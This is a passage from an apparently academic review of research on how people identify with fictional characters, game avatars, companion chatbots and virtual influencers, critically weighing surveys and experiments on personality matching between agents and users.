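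Several things could produce this pattern, and the study does not show which of them did. Fondness may come first, as in this example. Identification may come first, as Tukachinsky Forster argued, because a viewer who spends an episode seeing events through a character's eyes has to supply many thoughts the script leaves out, and her own come most readily. Or the likeness may be real but involve something the questionnaire didn't measure, such as a shared history or sense of humour. The actors may also have been poor judges of their characters, since a comedy character is partly what the audience makes of it. Poor judgments by the actors would make any real effect of similarity harder to see.

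Ooms and colleagues modeled felt similarity as a cause of identification. But they chose that direction themselves, and their data, from one questionnaire given after reading, would fit the opposite order about as well. The experiments are better evidence of how making a character more similar to the audience affects identification, and they show only a slight gain.

People also identify with characters who are nothing like them. Sanders, in *Identification with Characters in Narratives*, points out that audiences identify with villains and morally doubtful characters. Cohen and Tal-Or's survey of the field, *Antecedents of identification*, lists similarity as one of several influences, along with the viewing context, the way the story is told, and the traits of the audience and the character. For readers of a well-told story, similarity may be a minor influence.

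### Playing a character and making one

Game players make their character's decisions, so they don't have to choose whose viewpoint to take. Games are also where researchers have looked hardest for changes in how people see themselves. The *Call of Duty 2* experiment described earlier relied on players' descriptions of themselves, and players who have just been shooting at enemy soldiers can easily guess what result the researcher hopes for.

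Klimmt, Hefner and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Identification With Video Game Characters as Automatic Shift of Self-Perceptions* (2010). Their two experiments used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast people sort words. A participant might press one key for words about the self or soldiers, and another for words about other people or a contrasting topic. Then the pairings switch. Someone who links herself with soldiers, even slightly, will be faster when "me" and "soldier" share a key.

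People who had played a shooting game linked themselves more closely with soldiers, and people who had played a racing game linked themselves more closely with racing drivers. Mere exposure to guns or cars is not enough to explain this, because a player thinking about soldiers should sort soldier words faster whether or not they share a key with words about the self. Only a link between soldiers and the self would make sorting faster when the two share a key. The result also did not require players to resemble the characters, which fits the theory that players borrow properties they lack.

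The test is a limited measure of the self-concept. It detects small differences in how fast people sort words, and someone can link "me" and "soldier" quickly without believing she is brave. The experiments also did not test whether any effect lasted until the next day.

Many games also let players make the character. In *The Ideal Elf* (2007), Bessière, Seay and Kiesler asked players of the online game *World of Warcraft* to rate their own personalities and those of their main characters. Players gave the characters more favourable traits than they gave themselves. The difference was larger among players with lower psychological well-being, mainly because they rated themselves lower. The characters were closer to the people the players hoped to be, as one would expect from self-discrepancy theory.

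If that is common, resemblance is the wrong thing to look for in an avatar, and Wang and Sweetser (2022) found that making an avatar matters more than how closely it resembles the player. This may be because a player who spends half an hour on a character has invested effort in it and chosen what it will be good at. Her choices also express something about her, even when the character looks nothing like her. Similarly, people who had helped to build robots saw them as extensions of themselves.

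Kukshinov and Bowman would object that this is embodiment rather than identification, and that a questionnaire on player–avatar identification fails to separate the two. The objection is sound for anyone testing Cohen's theory, but it matters less for studying whether the experience changes how players see themselves, since either embodying a soldier or identifying with one could do that.

### When the character replies

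In one evening, a companion app user such as Nadia may adjust the personality of her companion, Juno, listen to Juno's stories, write Juno's lines in a role-play, and talk to Juno about herself. The findings on viewpoint are relevant to the stories, the findings on playing a role to the role-play, and the findings on making an avatar to the adjustments. The research on fiction is least useful for understanding ordinary conversation, which takes up most of the time.

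Studies of people talking to each other are closer to that case. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* analyses eight experiments on four topics, with 6,139 participants in all. Many of the practitioners and scholars surveyed for the paper expected a speaker of the listener's own age, gender or race to be more persuasive, but shared characteristics made no meaningful difference. The proposed explanation is that a speaker's attributes sway people mainly when they are not thinking hard, and a conversation makes them think. The experiments measured persuasion, so Nadia might still warm to an agent of her own age without taking its advice any more readily. But the result agrees with the story experiments, and both suggest that designers will gain little by matching an agent to its user's age and gender.

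Perceived similarity probably works differently with an agent that replies. A viewer can imagine that a rude television character is secretly shy, but this doesn't change how the character behaves. Juno adapts to her user, so if Nadia decides that Juno is shy underneath and writes to her as one shy person to another, Juno may well say she is afraid of speaking in seminars. With chatbots, perceived and measured similarity could therefore come to agree even if Nadia did not choose a character like herself.

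Researchers who study chatbots have one advantage over those who studied television. Cohen and Hershman-Shitrit had to rely on an actor's opinion of a character, but a chatbot leaves a complete record of what it wrote. A researcher can measure its manner in the first conversation and again in the fiftieth, and compare each measurement with the user's own writing and with how similar to the chatbot the user claims to be.

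## Surveys of identification with chatbots and virtual influencers

Survey researchers have only people's reports about an agent, with no transcripts to check them against, so the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Much of that wording comes from research on video games, where players control the characters.

### A questionnaire for characters that players control

Jan Van Looy and colleagues published the Player Identification Scale in 2012 for players of online role-playing games. Regnath and Elmezeny (2019), in *Me, myself and others*, explain that the scale measures a player's identification with their own character, with their guild (a lasting team of players) and with the game as a whole. Researchers who study AI agents have used the questions about the character.

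Those questions have three parts, and *Audio Matters Too* (2022), a study of game characters' voices, gives an example of each. For perceived similarity, players rate the statement "My character is similar to me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For wishful identification, they rate "I would like to be more like my character". For embodied presence, the feeling of being the character during play, they rate "In the game, it is as if I become one with my character". According to Regnath and Elmezeny, the first two ideas come from research on books and films, while embodied presence is specific to these games and reflects the player's active role.

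None of the three is identification in Cohen's sense. Nadia could use the scale to report that Juno is like her and that she wants to be like Juno, but not that she experienced the quarrel with the landlord from Juno's point of view.

In practice the parts also overlap a good deal. In *Self-Discrepancy and MMORPGs*, Courtois, Van Looy and colleagues gave an 18-item version to 304 *World of Warcraft* players. They report a consistency score of 0.96 out of 1, so players who agreed with some statements tended to agree with the rest. Those who felt similar to their character, for example, also tended to want to be more like it. They may have had different traits in mind, or all 18 items may have measured a general fondness for the character. When Regnath and Elmezeny tested their own questionnaire, their testers found several questions irritating because the phrasing was so similar.

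Even committed players scored low. Courtois and colleagues' players had subscribed for about three years on average and had played for 15 hours in the previous week, but their median score was 2.14. Players above the median saw their characters as closer to their ideal selves than those below it did. Courtois and colleagues treat this as direct evidence that players use characters to narrow the gap between who they are and who they want to be. The finding does rule out players making admirable characters purely to win the game, but a player could just as easily grow attached to a character after making it admirable.

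### Rewording the questions for an agent

In *Effect of external characteristics of a virtual human being* (2024), Ashrafi, Neuhaus and colleagues translated the character questions into German and replaced "avatar" with "agent". The agents were talking figures on a screen that followed a script. Each of the 22 participants wrote down some of their own negative beliefs and designed two agents, one that looked like them and one that did not. Each agent then spoke the negative beliefs aloud, and the participant had to argue back. Participants answered the identification questions after designing each agent and again after arguing with it.

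Participants' identification score for the agent that looked like them was 2.54 out of 5 before it spoke, so most of what the questionnaire measured must have come from the agent's appearance and the work of designing it. After the confrontation, the score fell to 2.26, while the score for the dissimilar agent barely changed, from 1.38 to 1.35. The sample was only 22 people, and the agent recited users' worst thoughts, which few chatbots do, so the fall may not occur with a friendly agent. The result does show that a score based on an agent's appearance may not hold once the agent starts talking.

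Embodied presence changed least, and Ashrafi and colleagues were surprised at how high it was for a figure that nobody controlled. One explanation is that the script had the agent speak the participants' own thoughts, so their feeling of being the agent had some basis. Juno, however, says things Nadia has never thought. If Nadia agreed that she "becomes one" with Juno during a chat, she might only mean that she loses track of time.

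Researchers also disagree about whether asking people directly if they identify with a character measures similarity or a separate concept. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off* (2026) studied AI-generated copies of people's own voices and faces, and its questionnaire lists "I identify with the AI-generated voice" under perceived similarity, next to "The AI-generated voice resembles me". *Avatar Visual Similarity for Social HCI* (2024) measured facial similarity with one set of questions and used "I identify with this avatar" for a separate concept, explicit identification. It found no existing scale for that concept, and some of its questions were newly written. The same answer would count as evidence of similarity in the first study and as a possible result of similarity in the second.

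### From identification to brand loyalty

Fröbel (2025), in *The Bond of User-Chatbot Identification*, applied an avatar identification model to chatbots with avatars. Here the avatar represents the chatbot, whereas in a game it represents the player. Her model has the same three parts as Van Looy's scale: perceived similarity, embodied presence and wishful identification. In her results, each contributed to users' identification with the chatbot.

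Identification then predicted parasocial preference. Fröbel, Louis and Kenning (2026), in *On the Dark Side of AI Companions*, define this as a person's specific preference for a chatbot or similar technology, which grows out of good experiences with it and can lead the person to prefer that relationship to others, real or imagined. Parasocial preference in turn predicted preference for the chatbot's brand and loyalty to it. The strength of a link in the model depended on users' emotional empathy, their tendency to feel what others feel.

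If the chain is right, Nadia stays with her companion app because she identifies with Juno. But the last link may partly reflect wording. Someone who prefers talking to Replika is also likely to say she prefers the Replika brand, since the chatbot is its product. The role of empathy also doesn't show that users take the chatbot's perspective, because a person who feels for others easily could also become fond of a chatbot more easily.

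In *How psychological ownership contributes to the emergence of a parasocial preference* (2025), Fröbel also explains parasocial preference without identification, tracing it to users' sense that the chatbot is theirs. Fröbel and Kenning, in *What Motivates People to Prefer and Love Chatbots*, found that feeling competent and connected made people committed to a chatbot, and that commitment influenced their loyalty to it and their preference and love for it. All three accounts could be true, or identification, ownership and commitment could be three names for one general attachment that predicts preference and loyalty. To find out, a survey would have to measure all three in the same people and test whether each predicts anything that the other two do not.

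### Identifying with the other followers

Yin, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual influencer marketing*, use "identification" in yet another sense, to mean how far a person identifies with an influencer's community of followers. They surveyed 372 followers of virtual influencers, most aged 18 to 25, through a Chinese survey platform. This kind of identification comes from social identity theory, which concerns how belonging to a group shapes the way people see themselves, and it resembles a player's identification with a guild.

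They distinguished cognitive from affective identification. Cognitive identification means counting oneself as a member, as in "My self-identity is partly based on being a follower of this virtual influencer". Affective identification means feeling good about belonging, as in "I feel happy to be a follower and part of this influencer's community". They measured the parasocial relationship with statements such as "I think the virtual influencer is like an old friend".

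Affective and cognitive identification each predicted a stronger parasocial relationship. Among followers with equal cognitive identification, the model predicted that those one standard deviation higher in affective identification would feel 0.58 standard deviations closer to the influencer. The corresponding figure for cognitive identification was 0.31. Together with a few background details, such as age and length of following, the two kinds of identification accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how close followers felt to the influencer.

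The larger figure for affective identification is hard to interpret, because someone who thinks of an influencer as an old friend will naturally be happy to be a follower. Yin and colleagues found that answers to the two sets of questions differed enough to count statistically as separate measures, but this does not establish whether belonging to the community made people fond of the influencer or the other way round.

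Yin and colleagues also compared influencers that looked human, such as Miquela Sousa, a computer-generated young woman, with those that did not, such as Nobody Sausage, a sausage with limbs. Both kinds of identification were more strongly linked to the parasocial relationship among followers of human-like influencers. The difference was larger for affective identification, where the slope was 1.02 for human-like influencers and 0.72 for the others. The paper advises marketers that followers are more likely to form parasocial relationships with human-like influencers, but a steeper slope does not mean that these followers felt closer to them on average. The followers had also chosen their influencers, and those who chose a non-human character like Nobody Sausage may have wanted humor more than friendship.

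An experiment avoids that problem by assigning which influencer each person watches. Stein et al. (2022), in *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers*, compared reactions to a human streamer and a closely matched virtual one. Yin and colleagues report that parasocial responses to the two did not differ notably, although viewers thought the virtual streamer had a less human mind. They also cite a later study in which people formed weaker bonds with virtual influencers, so it remains unclear whether people respond differently to the two.

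### The need to belong and the "empty self"

In *Threatened and empty selves following AI-based virtual influencers*, Jin and Viswanathan (2024) surveyed 438 people in the United States online to find out who follows such influencers. Of these respondents, 121 said they had followed one. On a seven-point scale, followers averaged 4.87 for the need to belong, which includes disliking being alone and trying hard to avoid rejection, while non-followers averaged 4.00. Followers with a greater need to belong were also more willing to use virtual influencers in future, but non-followers showed no such link. This difference between the groups was only just statistically significant.

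Jin and Viswanathan connect this with the "empty self", Philip Cushman's 1990 term for a modern Western self that lacks community and tries to fill itself with food, consumer products and celebrities. The survey does not measure emptiness, so the connection depends on the need to belong. But people with close families and many friends may also dislike being alone. Nadia, in a new city, would probably score high on the need to belong whether or not her sense of self was empty.

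Followers averaged 4.46 on perceived threat to human identity and non-followers 3.70, and people who perceived more threat were more willing to use virtual influencers. Jin and Viswanathan suggest that people who feel threatened consume more to compensate. But the sample statements concern human influencers, as in "AI-based virtual influencers make human influencers worry about their own job security", and a person can agree with that without feeling any less human. Ferrari and colleagues measured threat to human identity much more directly by asking whether robots lessen the value of human existence.

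Threat also explained little of the difference between followers and non-followers in willingness to use virtual influencers. Followers scored 1.90 points higher, and mediation through threat accounted for 0.14 points of that, about 7 percent. Willingness correlated much more strongly with the belief that virtual influencers could offer personalised deals and advertisements (0.57) than with threat (0.24), so much of their appeal may be practical.

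Followers scored higher than non-followers on every scale in the survey, including worry about losing their own jobs to AI. These differences may be real, but agreeing with any of the sample statements raises the score, so followers would also score higher if they were simply more inclined to agree with statements.

Fröbel, Louis and Kenning also linked parasocial preference to poor control over chatbot use, in surveys of 280 Replika users and 274 Character.AI users. People's habits in answering surveys can create correlations like this, so the researchers added three questions about the colour blue. They used any correlation between liking blue and preferring the chatbot to estimate the effect of these habits and subtract it. Their main correlations remained after the correction. The method cannot remove the effect of a general fondness for the chatbot, because that fondness affects answers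 about the chatbot but not answers about blue.

### Cause, part or consequence

People in all these surveys answered every question at about the same time, so the researchers have to assume the order of events. In Fröbel's model, similarity leads to identification, which leads to preference. But people may first prefer a chatbot and then see themselves in it, as viewers in the Israeli television study may have done with characters they liked. Loneliness could also produce the whole pattern by making people keener to see a companion as similar and more reluctant to leave it. The same doubts would apply to a survey in which self-congruence and self-AI integration rose together.

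According to Regnath and Elmezeny, Van Looy's scale treats perceived similarity as a component of identification with a character. Fröbel's model treats it as an influence on identification. If similarity is a component, a person who feels more similar to the character identifies more by definition, so there is no effect to discover.

A component of identification can look like a cause of it because it is included in the total score. Suppose that similarity, embodied presence and wishful identification were uncorrelated and varied equally between people, and a researcher added them up to measure identification. Each would correlate with the total at 1/√3, or about 0.58, which most psychologists would call a strong relationship, even though none had influenced anything. A separate survey item such as "I identify with this chatbot" avoids this problem, but many people will read it as another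 way of asking whether the chatbot is like them.

Asking about similarity and identification separately lets researchers test whether one occurs without the other, although data alone cannot settle which definition is right. In Cohen's terms, the identification questions should be about the agent's goals and feelings during an episode, for example "I wanted the landlord to back down as much as Juno did". Nadia could agree with that statement about a character who was nothing like her.

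### Tests that could separate the explanations

To learn whether identification leads to attachment or the reverse, researchers could recruit people on the day they sign up for a companion app and ask them the same few questions every week. If identification comes first, a week in which a user identifies with the chatbot more than usual should precede a week in which they are more attached than usual. If attachment comes first, the order should be reversed. Comparing each user with their own average removes stable differences between people, such as a lonely temperament or a habit of ticking "agree", but not events that affect both identification and attachment at once, such as a quarrel with a friend. Short questionnaires make frequent measurement practical, and *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off* cut its questionnaires to a few questions for daily use.

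An experiment can assign what surveys only measure. Researchers could give new users an agent whose personality either matches or differs from theirs, and randomly choose whether it tells first-person stories or mostly asks about the user's day. If perceived similarity causes identification, matched users should share the agent's goals more, even on questions that don't mention similarity. If storytelling raises identification with an agent that users still describe as unlike them, identification and perceived similarity are separate. If storytelling also makes users say that the agent is like them, identification can produce perceived similarity, as Tukachinsky Forster suggested for fiction.

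Testing whether the scale suits an agent that replies to users requires a different comparison. Half of the participants could write Juno's lines in the argument with the landlord, and the other half could talk to Juno about it afterwards. The writers should score high on embodied presence and the talkers low. If the talkers scored just as high, the questions would be measuring something other than the feeling of being Juno, and a survey of chatbot users could not use them to measure identification.

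Ownership is easier to isolate. One participant designs an agent, a second receives an exact copy of it, and both talk to their agents for a month. If the designers became more loyal than the recipients, the character itself could not explain the difference, and the result would support Fröbel's ownership account over the identification account.

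## Experiments with agents that resemble the user

*Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) tested whether people prefer a computer with a personality like their own. The researchers used a personality test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then had each one work through a problem with a computer. The dominant computer gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive computer made suggestions, expressed little confidence and went second. Both followed a script and conveyed the same information. People matched with a computer of their own type rated it as friendlier and more competent, and they were more satisfied with the interaction and with their own performance. Wording and turn order were enough to produce these effects, though there were only 12 participants for each combination of person and computer.

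### Matching in free conversation

Language models allow researchers to replace the script with an open conversation. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, which *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves* describes for general readers. Each experiment recruited 100 people online, and the researchers analysed 89, 97 and 100 of them after excluding those who had talked too little. All three used a crossover design, in which every participant talked to two versions of the chatbot in random order and rated both. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

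The chatbots got their personalities from written instructions that included answers to a personality questionnaire, such as those an anxious person would give. The prompt also included instructions to talk like a person chatting with a friend, show interest in the other person and keep replies to two or three sentences. GPT-4 played an anxious and a non-anxious persona in the anxiety experiment (October 2023), and an extrovert and an introvert in the extroversion experiment (August 2024). In the mirror experiment (June 2025), participants answered a questionnaire on the "Big Five", the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-4.1 then played each participant's own profile and its exact opposite.

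The two GPT-4 experiments limited the model to its instructions and the last eight turns so that its persona would not drift towards the participant's writing style. This avoids a problem in studies of long-term companion app users, whose agents may have become like them through use.

After the chats, participants rated six statements about each chatbot from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statements covered enjoyment, wanting to chat again, feeling understood, feeling distant, feeling similar and feeling that the chatbot was different. The researchers reversed the scores for distance and difference, then averaged all six into an affiliation score. Because two of the six statements are about resemblance, a chatbot that participants recognised as like them would gain points even if they felt no closer to it. Still, the score correlated at 0.89 with an established questionnaire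 on feeling connected during a conversation. None of the statements covered taking the chatbot's perspective, so the experiments did not measure identification in Cohen's sense.

Castiello and colleagues emphasise that participants compared themselves with a program they knew had no psychology. But the researchers had told them that the chats were meant to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person, which invites the comparison.

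### Anxious and extroverted users

People with more anxiety symptoms felt closer to the anxious chatbot than calmer people did (rank correlation ρ = 0.30). Anxiety did not reliably predict closeness to the non-anxious chatbot.

Yet the sample as a whole preferred the non-anxious chatbot, giving it an average affiliation score of 0.61 against −0.20 for the anxious one, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. This is compatible with the correlation because an anxious participant could feel closer to the anxious chatbot than a calm participant did and still prefer the non-anxious one. The gap between a participant's two ratings narrowed as anxiety rose, so the correlation was not due only to anxious people giving higher ratings to everything.

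The non-anxious chatbot was not especially calm. It used words such as "spirit", "absolutely" and "awesome" more than the anxious one did, so participants were choosing between a worried chatbot and an enthusiastic one. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calm is hard to convey in a short written chat. If so, calm participants had no chatbot that was calm like them, which would explain why they did not feel especially close to the one meant to resemble them.

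The result for extroversion was similarly one-sided. More extroverted participants felt closer to the extroverted chatbot (rho 0.28), but introverts felt no closer to the introverted chatbot than extroverts did (rho 0.02). Overall, the difference in how close participants felt to the two chatbots was small enough to be due to chance.

In both experiments, participants described their own anxiety or extroversion only after the chats. Other experiments have tested whether talking to a chatbot can change how people describe themselves. If it can, some participants may have reported more anxiety because they had come to like an anxious chatbot. The mirror experiment avoids this problem because participants described themselves first.

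### A profile and its opposite

For the mirror experiment, Castiello and colleagues converted participants' answers to a scale from −2 to +2 and averaged them for each trait. Their example is a person who scores 2 for openness, 1 for conscientiousness, 0 for extraversion, −1 for agreeableness and −2 for neuroticism, which they write as [2, 1, 0, −1, −2]. Such a person is very curious, fairly organised, a little blunt and hard to upset. Reversing the signs gives the inverse profile, [−2, −1, 0, 1, 2], which belongs to someone incurious, rather careless, kind and very nervous. To find how far apart the two profiles are, the researchers subtract one from the other trait by trait, square the differences and add them up:

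(2 − (−2))² + (1 − (−1))² + (0 − 0)² + (−1 − 1)² + (−2 − 2)² = 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40

Each inverse score is the negative of the original, so each difference is twice the person's score, and the distance is four times the sum of the squared scores. In effect, the distance measures how far a person's self-description is from the middle of the scale. It is 0 for someone in the middle on every trait, whose two chatbots would have the same personality, and 80 for someone at an extreme on all five.

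As the researchers had predicted in their preregistration, participants felt closer to the mirror than to its inverse, by 0.57 standard deviations. That is three times the average effect of similarity on identification with fictional characters, although the two figures measure different responses. Of the 100 participants, 64% felt closer to the mirror. The preference was stronger when the two profiles were further apart, which was also preregistered, but this result only just reached statistical significance.

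### Likeness or pleasantness

The mirror chatbot also wrote more positive messages than the inverse chatbot, by one standard deviation, and fewer negative and mixed messages, by 0.74 standard deviations each. Participants may have preferred it simply because it was nicer.

This imbalance is a predictable result of the method, because people tend to describe themselves favourably. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) measured the Big Five in 150 American adults on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.08 for openness, 4.02 for agreeableness, 3.73 for conscientiousness, 3.48 for emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and 2.63 for extraversion. The inverse of this average person is closed-minded, disagreeable, disorganised and anxious, though slightly more outgoing. Most people would avoid such a character regardless of how similar it was to them.

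In the anxiety experiment, participants on average preferred the cheerful chatbot to the anxious one by 0.62 standard deviations, slightly more than participants in the mirror experiment preferred the mirror. Pleasantness alone could therefore produce an effect as large as the mirror's.

Castiello and colleagues also found that the evidence of a preference for the mirror was strongest among agreeable and extroverted participants. The preference increased with agreeableness, as it should if people want pleasant company. If they want likeness for its own sake, disagreeable people should prefer a disagreeable mirror just as agreeable people prefer an agreeable one. But the likeness explanation would also predict the increase if nearly everyone in the sample scored above the midpoint for agreeableness, because a higher score puts the two chatbots further apart. The results for neuroticism weakly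 favor likeness, since more neurotic participants also tended to prefer their mirror, which would have been the gloomier chatbot, but this trend was not statistically significant.

Pleasantness is a less likely explanation for the other two experiments' results. Every participant in them talked to the same two personas, so a persona that everybody found nicer would have raised everybody's ratings without making those ratings correlate with participants' own traits. Nass and colleagues' experiment had the same safeguard. Likeness therefore seems to affect closeness, but the correlations of about 0.3 are better evidence for this than the larger effect in the mirror experiment.

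The mirror experiment could separate the two explanations if each mirror talked to a stranger as well as to the person it copies. The chatbot would be equally pleasant by design in both conversations, so if the person it copies felt closer to it, likeness would be the better explanation. Castiello and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether participants still preferred the mirror when both chatbots' messages were about equally positive.

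The researchers concede that the chats were short and that all participants were native English speakers. OneReach.ai, which makes the conversational AI platform they used, funded two of them through a fellowship, and a third is its scientific adviser. The researchers state that the funders had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

### Shared opinions and experiences

The largest of these experiments found little benefit from matching personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss a topic, such as taxes on the rich or the value of space exploration, with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5-chat-latest. Each assistant was randomly assigned to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal.

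Participants found an assistant that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent, warm and satisfying to talk to. Matching personality did not help. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted assistant about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did and were less satisfied with it. Matching personality was associated with lower trust, though this association was only about a third as strong as the positive one between shared opinion and trust.

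The assistants' pleasantness does not explain the effect of opinion well, because those that argued for and against the proposals got similar average ratings for warmth and satisfaction. Each did better with people who agreed with it.

Both this experiment and Castiello and colleagues' suggest that introverts are not drawn to an introverted chatbot, but their results for extroverts conflict. The extroverted chatbot's advantage was greatest among extroverts in Castiello and colleagues' experiment and among introverts in Eder and colleagues'. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner and would have liked it to take the lead. That would matter more in a three-to-five-minute debate with a stranger than in a friendly chat. Also, Castiello and colleagues' participants talked to both personas, while each of Eder and colleagues'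 participants talked to only one. In research on fiction, similarity had larger effects when people could compare a similar character with a dissimilar one.

Participants rated assistants that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but they changed their own opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. This shows that people's ratings of an agent are a poor guide to how much it influences them. It doesn't show that disagreement is the better way to persuade, because people who already agree have less reason to change their opinions.

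Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Similarity Between Humans and Chatbots*, asked whether similarity makes people more willing to seek social support from a chatbot. They ran three experiments, one each on attitudes, personality and experience, with 205 participants in all. They do not name the model behind the chatbots in their abstract. People were more willing to seek support from a chatbot with attitudes or experiences like their own. In the personality experiment, they were more willing to seek it from one that displayed extroversion. As in Eder and colleagues' study, shared views seem to matter more than a shared personality.

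In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, similar attitudes made people more willing to seek support from the chatbot by making them feel closer to it. Similar experiences also made people feel closer to it, and made it seem better able to help. The experimenters assigned the similarity, so it came before the feeling of closeness. But closeness and willingness to seek support were both participants' reactions to the chatbot, so a general liking for it could have raised both.

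A chatbot that claims to share a user's past experiences is also a special case, because it hasn't lived through anything. Juno could tell Nadia that she too used to dread seminars, and Nadia might then trust her advice about them more. That trust would make sense with a human friend who had got over the same fear and might know how to do it, but Juno's story would have been invented to match Nadia's.

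### Moderate personalities and a match score

Castiello and colleagues gave their personas only high or low levels of each trait, except where a participant's own answers were moderate. Rahman and Desai also tested a middle level. They built three trip-planning assistants on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, with all five traits set to low in one, medium in another and high in the third. Each of the 150 participants had up to ten minutes to plan a day in New York City with one of the assistants.

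Northeastern University (2026) gives sample replies to a question about cultural activities in Manhattan. The low assistant suggested a Broadway show or the Museum of Modern Art and asked if either appealed. The medium assistant made the same suggestions, but called the museum's art "world-class" and the show "unforgettable", and asked what kind of activity interested the user most.

Participants rated the medium assistant higher than the low one on all six measures: intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, trust, likeability and intention to use it. They also found it more intelligent and likeable than the high one, even though the high one had the most agreeable and outgoing personality of the three. People may find too much personality distracting in a practical task.

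Rahman and Desai computed a score for how closely each participant's traits matched the assistant's. They took the straight-line distance between the participant's five trait scores and the assistant's, divided it by the largest possible distance (√80, or about 8.9) and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1 and the worst possible match scores 0. They gave the low, medium and high assistants values of 1, 3 and 5 on every trait.

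A weakness of this measure is that the match score depends heavily on which assistant people talked to. A person with the sample's average scores would get a match score of about 0.34 with the low assistant, 0.80 with the medium one and 0.62 with the high one, which is much the same order as in the participants' ratings. The actual medians were lower, at about 0.30, 0.72 and 0.54, but followed the same order.

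The match score correlated with all six ratings, at between 0.23 and 0.30. But once Rahman and Desai controlled for which assistant each person had used, it explained only about an additional 1 to 2.5 percent of the variance in trust, intelligence, enjoyment, likeability and intention to use. Only the increase for trust was statistically significant, and barely. Rahman and Desai conclude that matching contributes meaningfully and that a larger sample would be needed to detect its separate effect reliably. Their data are also consistent with matching having almost no effect beyond that of a well-judged, moderate personality. To separate the two effects, researchers would need assistants whose traits vary independently, so that an assistant could suit one participant and not another without being better or worse overall.

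### Designing an agent or letting it copy the user

In the studies described so far, researchers set the agent's personality before the conversation began. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, compared letting users design a chatbot's avatar with having the chatbot copy their writing style as they talk. Their 162 participants chatted for ten minutes with a companion built on GPT-4.1-nano. Some saw no avatar, some chose one of seven animals, and some described an avatar for an image model to draw. Separately, the chatbot either kept one friendly, moderately formal style or adapted its style to the user's.

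The adaptive version counted small words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions in the user's last five messages. Before each reply, it turned the counts into an instruction, for example to be casual and social. Participants did not know which version they had.

People who had designed their chatbot's avatar reported more rapport than those who had picked an animal from a gallery (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5). Brandt and Wang conclude that creative control builds rapport, but picking from the gallery may have reduced it, since neither group differed reliably from people whose chatbot had no avatar. People who picked from the gallery were also more likely to talk about the AI system itself, which tended to go with lower rapport. The result gives some support to the idea that people grow attached to an agent they feel they own, but designing an avatar had no significant effect on the other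 six outcomes, including trust and satisfaction.

Participants found the chatbot with a constant style more satisfying, more personal and more human-like than the one that copied their style. They even rated it as better at adapting to the way they talked (4.14 against 3.74). Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive chatbot's style changed so much between messages that it no longer seemed like a single character.

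A simpler explanation is that the copying didn't work very well. Averaged over the whole conversation, the adaptive chatbot matched users' style no more closely than the constant one did. It only kept the match from declining as the chat went on. Participants may therefore have been right not to notice any extra likeness. The study is better evidence against this method of copying, used with a very small model, than against similarity in general.

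An early study suggests that people can enjoy an agent that becomes more like them. Moon and Nass (1996), in *Adaptive Agents and Personality Change*, had 88 dominant and submissive people work with a scripted computer for two rounds. People liked the computer more, and found it more useful, when it began as the opposite type and changed to their own than when it matched them throughout. Moon and Nass explain this with gain-loss theory, which holds that people respond more to someone whose behaviour becomes rewarding than to someone who is always rewarding. However, average liking was also higher for a computer that changed away from the user's type (5.91) than for one that matched throughout (5.12), so some of the liking may have come from the change itself.

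Moon and Nass's computer changed once, between rounds, while Brandt and Wang's could change before every reply. People can easily notice a single change and read it as a response to them, whereas constant small changes may just seem erratic. Juno adapts to Nadia over weeks, slowly enough that Nadia may never notice a change and may think Juno was like her from the start.

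## Experiments on how talking to an agent changes self-description

As Juno becomes more like Nadia, Nadia's description of herself may also shift toward Juno's traits. Researchers first found this kind of shift in conversations between people. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations* (2024), Christopher Welker and colleagues put people into groups of four, had each member talk with the other three, and asked them to describe themselves before and after. Partners described themselves more similarly after talking, an effect the paper calls inter-self alignment. The more alike two partners became, the more they enjoyed the conversation and wanted to talk again, provided that both had shifted their self-descriptions.

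Izuma and Kakinuma objected that ratings can converge without any conversation, because people answer a questionnaire more consistently the second time they see it. Suppose two people would both, on reflection, rate their generosity 60 out of 100. The first time, one answers 50 and the other 70. The second time, knowing the questions, they answer 57 and 63. The difference has fallen from 20 to 6, though they haven't talked or changed their minds about themselves.

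Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025), in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, tested the objection on 64 new people, who rated themselves twice, about a day apart, without an arranged conversation in between. Their ratings converged too, so the objection was sound. But people who had talked converged more, by 0.54 standard deviations over all their conversations and by 0.28 after the first. The smaller figure is the better benchmark for chatbot experiments, which usually involve one conversation. The researchers recruited the comparison group separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. 森﨑 (2025), *自己間整合における会話要因の検証*, a student thesis that Izuma supervised, pooled three datasets and also found that conversation added to convergence, even after allowing for how different the partners were at the start.

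### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) adapted Welker's procedure to a chatbot to look for self-concept alignment, the movement of a person's self-description towards an agent's measured traits. The 92 participants, all adults in the United States, rated themselves from 0 to 100 on 12 flattering traits, such as cheerful and loyal, and 8 unflattering ones, such as jealous and stingy. They then chatted with GPT-4o and rated themselves again.

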